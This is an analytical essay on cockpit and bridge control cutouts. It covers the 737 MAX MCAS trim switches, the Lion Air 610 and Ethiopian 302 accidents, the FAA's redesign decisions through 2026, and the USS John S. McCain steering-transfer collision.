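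A pilot close to a stall usually pulls the column back, so the column switches would have blocked MCAS just when Boeing wanted it to work. Boeing therefore let MCAS bypass the switches, and pulling back no longer stopped the trim from running against the pilot. The A300 at Nagoya had also lacked this protection.

Two other features made a false activation worse. According to Lemme, MCAS ran the motor about three times as fast as automatic trim normally did with the flaps up. He also found that with the flaps up, the thumb switches could not trim below about 3.9 units, while automatic commands could use almost the whole range. MCAS could therefore move the stabiliser further nose-down than the pilots' own switches could.

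### Why the thumb switches only interrupted MCAS

While a pilot pressed a thumb switch, a relay blocked the automatic commands and the pilot controlled the trim motor. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, which trimmed nose-down again if the sensed angle of attack was still high five seconds later. The FAA (2020) found that each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of how far nose-down it already was, so repeated commands could move it further than the elevator could counteract.

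The thumb switches therefore overrode MCAS without disengaging it. Boeing's design relied on pilots trimming fully back to neutral after each MCAS command, so that the next one would start from neutral.

The recorder on Lion Air Flight 610 makes it possible to estimate how long that took. In one exchange, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 6.19 to 4.67 units in 6 seconds, and the captain then moved it back to 6.27 with 8 seconds of thumb trim. MCAS was moving it at about 0.25 units per second and the captain at 0.2. If MCAS runs for m seconds and the pilot then trims for p seconds, the result is:

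change in units = 0.2p − 0.25m

To undo an MCAS command, the pilot has to trim for 1.25 times as long as the command lasted, so an 8-second command takes 10 seconds on the switch. A pilot who trims for only one second after each 8-second command loses 1.8 units per cycle, and three cycles take the stabiliser from 5.5 units almost to zero.

### The old and new cutout switches

On the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, the right aisle-stand switch, labelled "AUTO PILOT", disables only the automatic commands, and the left one disables the thumb switches. On the MAX, either switch disables both. Baker and Gates (2019) describe this difference in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, a Seattle Times article that compares the two models' flight manuals. Lemme's diagrams show that the MAX's control current runs through the two switches in series, so opening either one cuts power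 to the motor.

Accounts differ on what the NG's left switch does. In Satcom Guru's *Trim Cutout with Severe Out-of-Trim Stabilizer can be difficult to recover* (2019), Lemme writes that it removes power from the motor (e = 0 in the switch model). In the other account, it disables only the thumb switches (h = 0). In both, the right switch sets a to 0 and leaves the pilots' thumb switches working.

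| Moved to cutout | 737 NG | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Right switch only | a = 0: the thumb switches still work | e = 0: only the hand wheels work |
| Left switch only | h = 0 or e = 0: the thumb switches don't work | e = 0: only the hand wheels work |
| Both switches | Only the hand wheels work | Only the hand wheels work |

The NG's switches thus allow a selective cutout, while the MAX's allow only a common cutout. Having either MAX switch at cutout also prevents the autopilot from engaging, so the crew has to fly by hand.

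Pilots moving to the MAX had little chance to learn of the change. Baker and Gates report that the FAA's list of differences between the models mentioned only the new names on the switch panel. KUOW's *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says* describes the new switches as physically inseparable, but they were still two separate switches side by side, which Boeing had changed to do the same thing.

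### 28 October 2018: the crew that used the cutout

On 28 October 2018, Lion Air engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on one of the airline's MAXs. The replacement read 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error during an earlier repair, and the engineers did not detect the error when they fitted the sensor.

On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the false reading set off the captain's *stick shaker*, a motor that vibrates the column to warn of a stall. According to Fortune (2018), it ran for almost all of the roughly 90-minute flight. MCAS repeatedly trimmed nose-down until the crew moved the cutout switches. They flew the rest of the way without electric trim and landed safely. A post in the pilots' forum thread *Indonesian aircraft missing off Jakarta* (2018) says the crew restored the electric trim to test it, got more nose-down commands and switched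 it off again. That would have confirmed their diagnosis, but the post is anonymous and gives no source.

The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could diagnose and handle the problem with existing procedures. One success is weak evidence for that, especially since the next crew had the same fault on the same aeroplane and did not solve it. The flight does show that a common cutout can be enough when the pilots can still trim by hand.

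In the maintenance log, the crew reported disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for the system that makes the control column harder to move at high speed. They did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout. The engineers in Jakarta flushed the left-hand air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and returned the aeroplane to service with the faulty sensor still in place. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the fault, but Boeing's software showed it only on aeroplanes with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

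### Lion Air 610: overriding MCAS for five minutes

Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway.

| Local time | Event | Stabiliser after it |
|---|---|---|
| 06:22:33 | The flaps reach the up position and MCAS trims nose-down for 10 seconds | 3.8 units |
| 06:22:41 | The captain asks for the flaps to come out again and trims nose-up | 4.7 units |
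| 06:25:27 | The flaps are fully up again and MCAS resumes | |
| 06:25:27–06:30:42 | MCAS trims nose-down 21 times, and the captain trims back each time | 4.5 to 6.3 units |
| 06:30:48 | The captain asks the first officer to take over | |
| 06:31:00 | MCAS trims for 8 seconds, and the first officer trims back for 1 second | 3.5 units |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS trims for 8 seconds while the first officer pulls with 82 pounds (365 newtons) | 1.3 units |
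| 06:31:43 | MCAS trims for 4 seconds, and the pull reaches 93 pounds | 0.3 units |
| 06:31:54 | The recording stops | |

The recorded commands for those five minutes add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down trim by MCAS and about 120 seconds of nose-up trim by the captain. He therefore trimmed for 1.25 times as long as MCAS, the ratio needed to break even under the formula. He kept the aeroplane flyable without knowing that MCAS existed, but he had to respond about every 15 seconds and never got rid of the problem.

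After taking over, the first officer trimmed nose-up for only about 10 seconds, while MCAS trimmed nose-down for more than 23. He mostly pulled on the column instead, and within 47 seconds the stabiliser went from 5.4 units almost to its nose-down limit. Nothing on the voice recording suggests that the captain told him how much trim the aeroplane had needed. Any override that works only while someone keeps using it is vulnerable at a handover, because the next person has to discover the same routine.

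The crew had also stopped MCAS once by accident. It worked only with the flaps up, so it was inactive while they were partly extended between about 06:22:48 and 06:25:27. Other automatic trim, probably the speed trim, continued, but the thumb switches worked normally. Extending the flaps was therefore another selective cutout, much like switching off an air data unit on the Lufthansa A321. Nobody had told the pilots that the flaps had this effect, and they retracted them again without discussing it. Extending the flaps would still have been a poor substitute for a switch, because pilots must not do so above a set speed.

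Fortune reports questions about why the crew did not use the cutout switches in the roughly 10 minutes they spent assessing the aeroplane. This was probably partly because the fault did not look like a classic trim runaway, in which the motor keeps running. MCAS stopped whenever the captain pressed his trim switch. The hand wheels turn whenever the stabiliser moves, and the speed trim often turns them when a 737 is climbing in manual flight, so the movement alone was not alarming. Meanwhile, the first officer was working through the unreliable airspeed checklist, answering air traffic control and trying to make sense of several other alerts.

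On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, pilots received instructions on uncommanded trim but no formal training.

### Ethiopian 302: using the cutout too far out of trim

Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right never exceeded about 15 degrees.

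| Local time | Event | Stabiliser after it |
|---|---|---|
| 08:39:23 | The captain engages the autopilot on his third attempt | 4.6 units |
| 08:39:56 | The autopilot disengages itself | 4.6 units |
| 08:40:00 | The flaps reach the up position and MCAS trims for 9 seconds | 2.1 units |
| 08:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 units |
| 08:40:22 | MCAS trims again, until the captain interrupts it | |
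| 08:40:28 | The captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 units |
| About 08:40:38 | The crew move the switches to cutout | 2.3 units |
| 08:40:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the motor has no power | 2.3 units |
| 08:41:47 | The first officer offers to trim by hand | 2.3 units |
| 08:41:56 | He tells the captain that it is not working | 2.3 units |
| About 08:43:11 | The crew have restored the power, and a pilot briefly trims nose-up twice | 2.3 units |
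| 08:43:21 | MCAS trims for 5 seconds | 1.0 unit |
| 08:43:44 | The recording ends | |

The first officer suggested the cutout within 40 seconds of the first MCAS command, so the crew had probably understood the point of the new instructions. The switches worked, since the third MCAS command had no effect. But the stabiliser was still more than 2 units from where the autopilot had left it, and the pilots had to correct it by hand while pulling on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 420 newtons).

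Aviation Safety Network notes that the captain's 9-second input cancelled the second MCAS command but did not bring the aeroplane back into trim. Baker and Gates report that a note at the bottom of the runaway-stabiliser checklist suggested using the electric trim to relieve the forces before moving the cutout switches. At the rate seen on the Lion Air flight, trimming from 2.3 to 4.6 units would have taken the captain about 12 more seconds. After releasing the thumb switch, he would have had 5 seconds to move a cutout switch before MCAS trimmed again.

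Because a common cutout also disables the pilots' electric trim, they have to trim the aircraft before they use the cutout. A crew struggling to keep the nose up may notice only that the automatic function is trimming the nose down and that two switches will stop it.

### Why the hand wheel was so heavy

The stabiliser pivots like a seesaw, with the screw holding its front edge and the elevator attached at the back. When MCAS has trimmed nose-down and the pilot pulls the column, the elevator tilts up and the air pushes the back of the tail down, which presses the front edge up against the screw. To trim nose-up, the pilot has to wind the front edge down against that load. Lemme's diagrams on Satcom Guru imply that pulling the column to keep the nose up also makes the hand wheel hard to turn.

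The tail model from the first section, in which holding a mistrim of s takes s/k of elevator, gives a rough idea of the load at airspeed V:

load on the screw ∝ V² · s / k

The load is proportional to the mistrim and to the square of the airspeed. The Ethiopian aeroplane was flying at 332 knots when the crew used the cutout and at about 367 knots two and a half minutes later. With the same mistrim, the load would be about 76 per cent greater at 332 knots than at 250 knots, and would grow by another 22 per cent by 367 knots. This estimate is crude because it ignores the air load on the stabiliser itself and the way the correct trim setting changes with speed. The Independent attributes the failed manual trim to the very high speed, but the failure also required the mistrim.

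Boeing had known about the problem for decades. The 737 NG training manual that Lemme reproduces warns that large air loads may require both pilots to turn the wheels. A 1982 manual for the 737-200 describes a "roller coaster" technique for extreme cases. The pilot raises the nose well above the horizon, relaxes the pull to reduce the load on the screw, winds in some trim while the nose drops, and repeats.

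The Ethiopian crew could not easily do any of this. The nose rose when both men pulled and fell when only one did, so it was hard for either to let go of the column to turn a wheel. The first officer's attempt lasted nine seconds at most. They were only about 1,500 feet above the airport when they used the cutout, so relaxing the pull was frightening. Reducing the thrust would have helped by slowing the aeroplane, but the engines stayed close to take-off power for most of the flight. The captain had several alerts to deal with, and the overspeed warning did not sound until more than 40 seconds after the cutout.

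The crew had climbed to about 6,200 feet above the airport when they restored power to the electric trim, probably to get the thumb switches back. They also tried to engage the autopilot. But they pressed the thumb switch only twice, briefly, and MCAS trimmed again about five seconds after the second press.

### Would the old switches have saved Flight 302?

Lemme told Baker and Gates that with the NG's switches, Boeing could have instructed pilots after the Lion Air crash to move only the "AUTO PILOT" switch and continue with normal thumb trim. "There's no doubt in my mind that they would have been fine," he said.

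Boeing replied that its procedure had always been to move both switches, on the NG as well as the MAX, so the new wiring matched what pilots already did. The company kept two switches "for commonality of the crew interface". A Boeing test pilot and an airline captain who spoke for a pilots' union could not recall any procedure that used only one.

Boeing's answer shows that a crew following the checklist lost nothing through the change, but it doesn't explain what the new wiring was for. Lemme could find no benefit in it. A reader of Satcom Guru suggested redundancy, since with two switches in series, either can cut the power if the other fails. That would fit the new labels, which stand for "primary" and "backup", but it is a guess.

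The outcome with the old switches would have depended on what the crew did with them.

| What the crew does with NG switches | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Moves both to cutout, as the checklist requires | The same heavy hand wheel |
| Moves both, then restores both | MCAS returns, as it did on Flight 302 |
| Moves both, then restores only the left one | The thumb switches return and MCAS stays off |
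| Moves only the right one | MCAS stops and the thumb switches keep working |

With the checklist unchanged, the crew would most likely have moved both switches and still lost electric trim. The old wiring would then have helped only if they had thought to restore the left switch alone. Lemme's argument is much stronger if the November 2018 instructions had also been different, as he proposed. The crew went without electric trim for about two and a half minutes, and about 12 seconds on the thumb switch could have brought the stabiliser back to 4.6 units.

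This assumes that the motor could still move the stabiliser. Aviation Safety Network reports that the trim stopped at about 2.3 units several times for unknown reasons, which might suggest a blockage. The longest input can be explained more simply, since seven seconds of MCAS at 0.25 units per second would have moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to about 0.55, and nine seconds of thumb trim at 0.2 units per second would have brought it back to 2.35. Lemme also says that the motor's designers intended it to keep working under severe mistrim. The short inputs are weak evidence because a brief press hardly moves the stabiliser.

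It also assumes that the captain would have kept pressing the switch. He had let go after nine seconds, while the column was still very heavy, and the last two presses were brief. With MCAS off, though, releasing the switch too early would only have delayed him, because nothing would have undone the trim he had already put in.

Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, objects that choosing between switches adds complexity at the worst moment. A pilot pulling with 80 to 100 pounds of force needs something instinctive to do. The fault may also be in the motor or a thumb switch, in which case the right-hand switch alone would not stop the stabiliser. If the crew took two seconds to notice this, a motor running at 0.25 units per second would move the stabiliser another half unit. That would do little harm compared with losing electric trim every time. The old switches also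 allowed a procedure that meets Moss's objection. The crew could turn both switches off at once without diagnosing the fault, then turn the left one back on when they needed to trim. If the stabiliser started running again, they could turn that switch off again.

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done with the switches they had. The Ethiopian final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and calls its activation "unrecoverable". According to Aviation Week, the NTSB told the Ethiopian investigators that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. France's BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian findings about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS first activated.

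The NTSB's view is plausible for a crew that reduced thrust, trimmed fully with the thumb switches and then used the cutout. The 28 October flight supports it to some extent. But that recovery depended on doing these steps in the right order within a few seconds, with the stick shaker running and the aeroplane close to the ground. With the old right-hand switch and an instruction to use it, the crew could have cut out MCAS first and trimmed afterwards. This is a good reason to give such a function its own off switch, although the FAA did not require one when it cleared the MAX to fly again in 2020.

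## Boeing 737 MAX, 2020–2026: why the FAA did not require a separate off switch

On 20 November 2020, the FAA ended the 737 MAX's grounding after more than 20 months. It required new software for MCAS, the automatic trim function that had pushed the nose down on both accident flights, but left the two cutout switches on the aisle stand unchanged. The new software turns MCAS off when the sensors disagree, and the FAA concluded that pilots did not need a separate switch to turn it off.

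### How the new MCAS limits itself

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) sets out the changes and answers about 230 public submissions.

| | Original MCAS | MCAS since November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | One | Both |
| Sensors more than 5.5 degrees apart for a set time | No comparison | MCAS and speed trim stop for the rest of the flight |
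| Sensed angle stays high | Repeated commands | One command |
| Pilot presses and releases a thumb switch | MCAS resets and can trim again | MCAS does not reset |
| Furthest stabiliser position | No limit that protected pitch control | The column alone can still control pitch |

The comparison would have stopped MCAS on both accident flights, where the two sensors differed by far more than 5.5 degrees.

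Pilots' unions and relatives of people killed on the Ethiopian flight wanted at least three sources of angle-of-attack data, so that the computers could reject one bad reading and keep MCAS running. The FAA replied that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS, so the function may stop. Letting it stop avoids the problem on the Lufthansa A321, whose computers had three readings and rejected the correct one, but this approach suits only functions that the aeroplane can do without.

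After one command, MCAS can act again only if the sensed angle falls well below the trigger level and then rises past it. Repeated commands could still add up, so the software also limits the stabiliser's position. In an example using the hypothetical tail from the first section, with 15 degrees of elevator travel and k = 0.5, each command moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, the new limit is 5 degrees out of trim, and the pilot never trims back.

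| MCAS commands | Out of trim without the limit | Elevator needed | Out of trim with the limit | Elevator needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5° | 5° | 2.5° | 5° |
| 2 | 5° | 10° | 5° | 10° |
| 3 | 7.5° | 15° (full travel) | 5° | 10° |
| 4 | 10° | 20° (more than it has) | 5° | 10° |

The limit always leaves the pilot with 5 degrees of elevator. The new software also reduces the number of commands that one stuck sensor can produce from four to at most one.

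Boeing also dealt with faults in the flight control computers. In its review of the redesign, the FAA describes an extremely remote computer failure that would have required the pilots to act quickly. Boeing added a monitor that lets the two computers check each other's trim commands and shut down erroneous ones.

MCAS still bypasses the column switches while it is trimming, as it did in the original design. Two commenters asked for the older arrangement, without this bypass, but the FAA answered that this would prevent MCAS from working at all.

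### What the pilots keep when MCAS stops

In the switch model, the new software sets *a* to 0 for MCAS and speed trim and leaves *e* and *h* at 1. The aisle-stand cutout still sets *e* to 0.

| | The software stops MCAS | The crew use the cutout |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb switches | Work | Don't work |
| Hand wheels | Work | Work |
| Autopilot | Usually available | The runaway-stabiliser checklist forbids it |
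| Warning lights | Come on when the software stops MCAS | Come on only when a computer next commands trim and the motor doesn't respond |

When the software stops MCAS, the crew see a general caution light and one labelled "SPEED TRIM FAIL", but they may not see the cause. The separate "AOA DISAGREE" message appears only if the sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, so a 7-degree difference would stop MCAS without triggering the message. The FAA justifies the different thresholds by saying that healthy sensors differ more at low speed, when the aeroplane is more likely to fly slightly sideways. The message has to work at all speeds, whereas MCAS works only with the flaps up.

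### The two requests for an off switch

Some commenters asked for a dedicated MCAS switch, separate from the aisle-stand cutout. They suggested a guard, a light to show when MCAS was inoperative and a warning sound. The FAA replied that pilots could now keep control with the column alone, that existing lights already indicated a failure, and that the aisle-stand cutout could stop MCAS if everything else failed.

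Others wanted the cutout switches of earlier 737s, one of which stops automatic trim but leaves the thumb switches working. The FAA similarly answered that when the computers detect a failure, the software stops MCAS and the pilots can still use their thumb switches. Those switches stop working only if the pilots use the aisle-stand cutout, and the pilots can then trim with the hand wheels.

The older cutout would be more useful than a dedicated MCAS switch because it stops MCAS, speed trim and the autopilot from moving the stabiliser. The hand wheels turn when any of the three is moving it, so a crew with an MCAS switch would have to work out which function was at fault. But restoring the older cutout would also have required a new checklist, because the old checklist used both switches.

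Two commenters proposed a third method, extending the flaps, which also stops MCAS and had done so by accident on the Lion Air flight. The FAA rejected it because extending the flaps at high speed could damage them and make the aeroplane hard to control.

The FAA's replies reflect the limited purpose of an airworthiness directive, which is to correct a particular unsafe condition. The agency says it checks whether a manufacturer's design meets the rules and does not prescribe designs. It therefore had to decide only whether the redesigned MAX was safe enough with a common cutout, not whether a selective one would be better. The FAA does not cite any advantage of the MAX's wiring over the earlier arrangement in its replies.

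Cost alone does not explain why the FAA left the switches unchanged. The same directive required airlines to separate some of the trim system's wires, at up to 79 hours of work and $10,505 per aeroplane. Mechanics were therefore already working on that system, although a new cutout would also have needed design work, testing and pilot training.

### Tests of the hand wheels

The FAA's case for keeping the common cutout depends partly on whether pilots can turn the hand wheels. Several pilots' unions, Ethiopian Airlines and the aviation authority of the United Arab Emirates raised concerns about this. One commenter wrote that the wheel takes 15 turns to move the stabiliser by one degree and proposed a yearly strength test for pilots.

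The FAA describes three kinds of evidence:

- Engineers calculated the force on the wheel for different combinations of air pressure and mistrim.
- Testers measured the strength of men and women with a range of body sizes.
- FAA pilots flew the aeroplane at up to its maximum operating speed, with more mistrim than any failure of the new MCAS could cause.

The FAA concluded that turning the trim wheels did not take exceptional strength or special technique. It attributed the Ethiopian crew's difficulty to a large mistrim combined with excessive speed. The new software limits the mistrim that MCAS can cause. The revised checklist states that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn and that both pilots can turn it together.

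This is good evidence that pilots could use the wheels after an MCAS failure. Halving the mistrim halves the load on the screw, according to the rough formula in the account of the accidents. But the reply doesn't give any measured forces or the number of people tested, so outsiders can't judge the margin. The FAA also declined to release Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS, citing the law that protects trade secrets. The flight tests did not cover the speeds the Ethiopian aeroplane reached late in its flight, when its overspeed warning was sounding.

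Trimming with the hand wheel is slow even when the wheel is easy to turn. Suppose a crew need to change the trim by 4 degrees between cruise and landing. A thumb switch would do this in 20 seconds at the rate recorded on the Lion Air flight. The hand wheel would take 60 turns, at 15 turns per degree, while the pilots were also flying the approach without an autopilot.

### Faults that the computers miss

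The FAA's argument is strongest for a single faulty sensor, which the computers can detect by comparing it with the other. Comparing them does not reveal a fault if both sensors are wrong by a similar amount, for example after a bird strike on each side. If one sensor's electrical circuit has already failed, MCAS continues with the other sensor for the rest of the flight, and the computers have nothing to compare it with.

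The FAA calls a second, undetected failure in that situation "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean no more than once in a billion flight hours. Such estimates depend heavily on whether the failures are independent. If each sensor gives a wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours and the failures are independent, both sensors fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 comes from a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice, that cause alone produces a double failure once in 100 million hours, a hundred times as often.

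The redesign also limits what MCAS can do if both sensors falsely read high. MCAS trims once and stops within its limit. The pilots can hold the nose up with the column and trim back with the thumb switches without setting off another command. The FAA tested this outcome and found that the pilots could control it. The single command and the position limit therefore protect the crew from undetected sensor faults more than the sensor comparison does.

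The crew may still use the cutout unnecessarily. The runaway-stabiliser checklist applies if the stabiliser moves continuously or "in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions", which includes movement from a false MCAS command. A crew following the checklist could lose their thumb switches to stop a function that had already finished. They would probably still land safely, but with a slower way to trim and no autopilot, after a fault they could have corrected with the thumb switches in a few seconds. A selective cutout would let them respond to the same unexplained movement without losing electric trim.

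A fault outside the computers could be worse. Boeing's service information describes a short circuit between trim-control wires and a power source that would make the stabiliser run away. The position limit in the MCAS software cannot stop a motor commanded by a short circuit. If the motor moved the stabiliser at 0.2 degrees per second and the crew took 10 seconds to stop it, they would have 2 degrees to undo by hand. A selective cutout would help if the short was in wiring that carried only automatic commands, but not if it was in the motor or in wiring shared by automatic and pilot commands. The FAA required the wires to be separated, which makes such a short less likely.

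The evidence supports the FAA's conclusion that the new software corrected the fault behind the two crashes. It gives much less support to keeping the common cutout, because a selective cutout would still help in some cases that the software cannot handle.

### Silencing a false stall warning

Stopping MCAS does not stop the stick shaker, which vibrated the captain's column on both accident flights. Three pilots' unions, Ethiopian Airlines and the Emirati authority were among those who wanted a way to stop false warnings, including a procedure for pulling the shaker's circuit breaker. Another commenter warned that such a procedure could be unsafe.

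The FAA evaluated the procedure and refused to add it. It acknowledged that the shaker was distracting but found that this did not affect control of the aeroplane. Some pilots could not easily reach the breakers from their seats, and the extra steps would lengthen an already demanding checklist for unreliable airspeed. A pilot might also create another hazard by pulling the wrong breaker, a substitution error much like the one on the Delta 767.

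These are good reasons not to use a circuit breaker as an off switch, but weaker reasons to leave the crew with no way to silence the shaker. A labelled switch within reach would avoid most of the difficulties. Even if the shaker doesn't affect control, it distracts the crew. Pilots who cannot hear each other or read a checklist easily may take longer to find the real fault.

Canada's regulator gave the distraction more weight. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the regulator held that the constant noise and vibration affected pilots' ability to keep flying safely, and required Boeing to add a switch.

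The US Congress later required something similar. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes two improvements that a 2022 law required across the MAX family: a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a means to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. In 2020 the FAA had dismissed a request for a way to silence the overspeed warning as unrelated to the unsafe condition. Air Data News' *FAA to review Boeing 737 MAX 10 crew alerting system* reports that in 2022 Congress also exempted the MAX 10, the longest version of the aeroplane, from a newer standard for cockpit alerts.

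### The MAX 10 and the deadlines

The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 (CAPA, *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026), and Boeing expects to begin deliveries in 2027 (KJZZ, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). The law sets the dates for changing the rest of the family by counting from the MAX 10's approval, not from the approval of the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August (FAA, 2026).

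| Deadline | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| October 2027, one year after certification | The FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate for any MAX whose design lacks the improvements |
| October 2029, three years after certification | Nobody may operate a MAX without them |

The FAA's plan gives the one-year and three-year periods, and AVweb gives the resulting months. The FAA's December 2025 notice to operators, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, describes these as restrictions on aircraft registered in the United States and says Boeing must bear the cost.

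Boeing describes five software monitors that check whether each sensor behaves as expected at particular moments. As the aeroplane lifts off, for example, the sensor's vane should briefly turn to a high angle, and once the aeroplane has gained speed, the reading should settle near zero. A sudden jump to a very high value together with a loss of current to the vane's heater suggests a bird strike. When a reading fails a check, the software blocks it or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message for the left or right sensor.

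These checks could catch some faults that comparing two sensors misses. If both sensors are wrong in the same way, their readings agree, but both may fail to respond correctly at take-off. The monitors can also show the crew which sensor has failed, whereas a disagreement between two sensors shows only that at least one is wrong.

Boeing says its engineers searched several million flight records and that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. It doesn't say how many failures there were. If a monitor catches all n independent failures in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 30 failures, the upper limit would be about 10 per cent. The result would also be weaker evidence if the engineers had used the same records to design the monitors. Boeing also doesn't say how often the monitors reject a healthy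 sensor.

The MAX 10 has a switch that pilots can pull to turn off the stick shaker if a fault still sets it off. An engineer quoted by Boeing says the switch makes the checklist easier to work through while the warning persists. However, a crew who mistook a real warning for a false one could silence it just before a stall. The new monitors reduce this risk by identifying many false warnings for the crew, but a warning can be false even without an "AOA FAIL" message.

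Neither improvement changes how pilots stop the automatic trim. The FAA's two notices and Boeing's description of the new system mention no change to the aisle-stand cutout switches. A MAX pilot will be able to silence a false stall warning with a dedicated switch, but using the cutout switches to stop the automatic trim will still disable the thumb switches too. The FAA expects the retrofit to include a new cockpit panel, so mechanics will have to work on the cockpit of every US-registered MAX already in service. That would have been a convenient time to change the cutout switches as well.

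## USS John S. McCain, 2017: losing track of which station was steering

The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain could steer from five stations, but only one at a time. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, in the Singapore Strait, steering control passed from one bridge console to another without anyone noticing. The sailor at the wheel reported that the steering had failed. The steering still worked, but nobody was using the console that had control, and the ship turned left into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

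The captain had switched to a mode that bypassed the steering computer to get more direct control, but this mode made it easier for the wheel to lose its connection to the rudders. No automatic function was moving the rudders against the crew's commands.

### Five stations and two ways to steer

*Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, 2018) describes the stations. The *helm*, on the bridge, has the ship's wheel. The *lee helm* beside it can take over thrust, the push from the two propellers, so that one sailor steers while another sets the speed. Touchscreens at the helm and lee helm control most functions. The bridge has two more stations, and *aft steering* is a backup station near the stern.

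| | Computer-assisted manual | Backup manual |
|---|---|---|
| How a sailor steers | With a wheel at the helm or aft steering, or on a screen | With a wheel at the helm or aft steering |
| What carries the command | The steering computer | Analogue circuits |
| How steering passes to another station | Sailors at both stations press a button | The new station can take it alone |

The switch model extends to several stations. Let W₁ to W₅ be the commands from the five stations:

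rudder command = h₁W₁ + h₂W₂ + h₃W₃ + h₄W₄ + h₅W₅

Exactly one of the h switches is 1 at any time, and the others are 0. The mode determines who can change which switch is 1. In computer-assisted mode, the station in control has to agree to give up control, while in backup manual any other station can take it without asking. The Navy's 2017 report, quoted in Paradies (2017), describes this as an "offer of control" that existed at all the other stations.

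Miller, Rose and colleagues investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica. They explain that the system was designed this way because, if an attack destroyed the bridge, sailors elsewhere would have to take over the steering without waiting for approval.

The helm and aft steering each also had a large red button labelled "Emergency Override to Manual". Pressing it transferred steering to that station from whichever station had it. This weakens the argument for letting every station take control alone, because aft steering could have used its button to take over from a destroyed bridge even if all ordinary transfers had needed two people. The lee helm, an arm's length from the wheel, had much less need to take the steering without the helmsman's agreement.

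### Why the captain chose backup manual

The Navy installed the touchscreen system on the McCain in 2016. In August 2017, the system raised 63 alerts, mostly about the steering, and most were quickly fixed. The captain was on his way to Singapore partly to have technicians check the system. According to Miller and colleagues, he had talked to two other captains in Japan, and all three thought the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. At about 04:36, after another false alarm, he ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual mode.

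The choice was understandable, because it removed a computer he distrusted from the path between the wheel and the rudders. But it also meant that two sailors no longer had to agree to a transfer. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) calls this the loss of a safeguard and concludes that it made the accidental transfer possible.

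Suppose a sailor takes the wrong control once in 100 transfers. If a second sailor has to confirm each transfer and independently misses one error in 100, a wrong transfer gets through once in 10,000. On the McCain, both sailors were expecting to transfer something, so the second might well have confirmed without reading the screen. If that happened one time in five, a wrong transfer would get through once in 500, still only a fifth of the rate without confirmation.

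The designers had combined two separate choices in one mode: which circuits carry the steering command and who may take control. A captain who distrusted the computer and wanted the simpler circuits also had to accept looser rules for transferring control. Since the system's software still managed transfers in backup manual, the designers could probably have kept the two-person rule there and left the override buttons for emergencies.

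### Three minutes in the Singapore Strait

Shortly before the accident, the regular helmsman went to get a meal and a sailor who had steered the ship alone only six times took the wheel. He was holding some right rudder against the current while adjusting the speed. The captain saw him struggling and ordered the lee helm to take over the thrust. The crew hadn't discussed this transfer beforehand, and the new helmsman could remember doing one only once or twice.

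| Local time | Event | Course | Station with the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 05:20 | The crew begin moving thrust control to the lee helm | 230° | Helm |
| 05:20:39 | The steering moves to the lee helm | 228° | Lee helm |
| About 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering | 228° | Lee helm |
| About 05:22:05 | The captain orders 10 knots, but only the left propeller slows | 216° | Lee helm |
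| About 05:22:45 | He orders 5 knots | | Lee helm |
| 05:23:01 | A sailor at aft steering presses the override button | 194° | Aft steering |
| About 05:23:15 | A sailor on the bridge presses the button there | | Helm |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | 183° | Aft steering |
| About 05:23:43 | Right rudder has almost stopped the turn | 177° | Aft steering |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker's bow hits the destroyer's left side | | Aft steering |

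The table combines times from the Singapore report and from Miller and colleagues, who put the helmsman's call at 05:20:39. The Singapore report puts the transfer at about that time and the call some 20 seconds later, which would have given him time to try the wheel before calling.

A more experienced sailor supervising both stations used a drop-down menu on the helm's screen to move the left propeller's control to the lee helm. Before he could move the right one, the helmsman called out that he had lost steering. Nobody has established exactly how the steering had also moved to the lee helm. The NTSB found no malfunction and, in its findings as reprinted by PassageMaker, judges that someone at the lee helm probably took the steering alone. All three sailors denied touching a control that could have done this.

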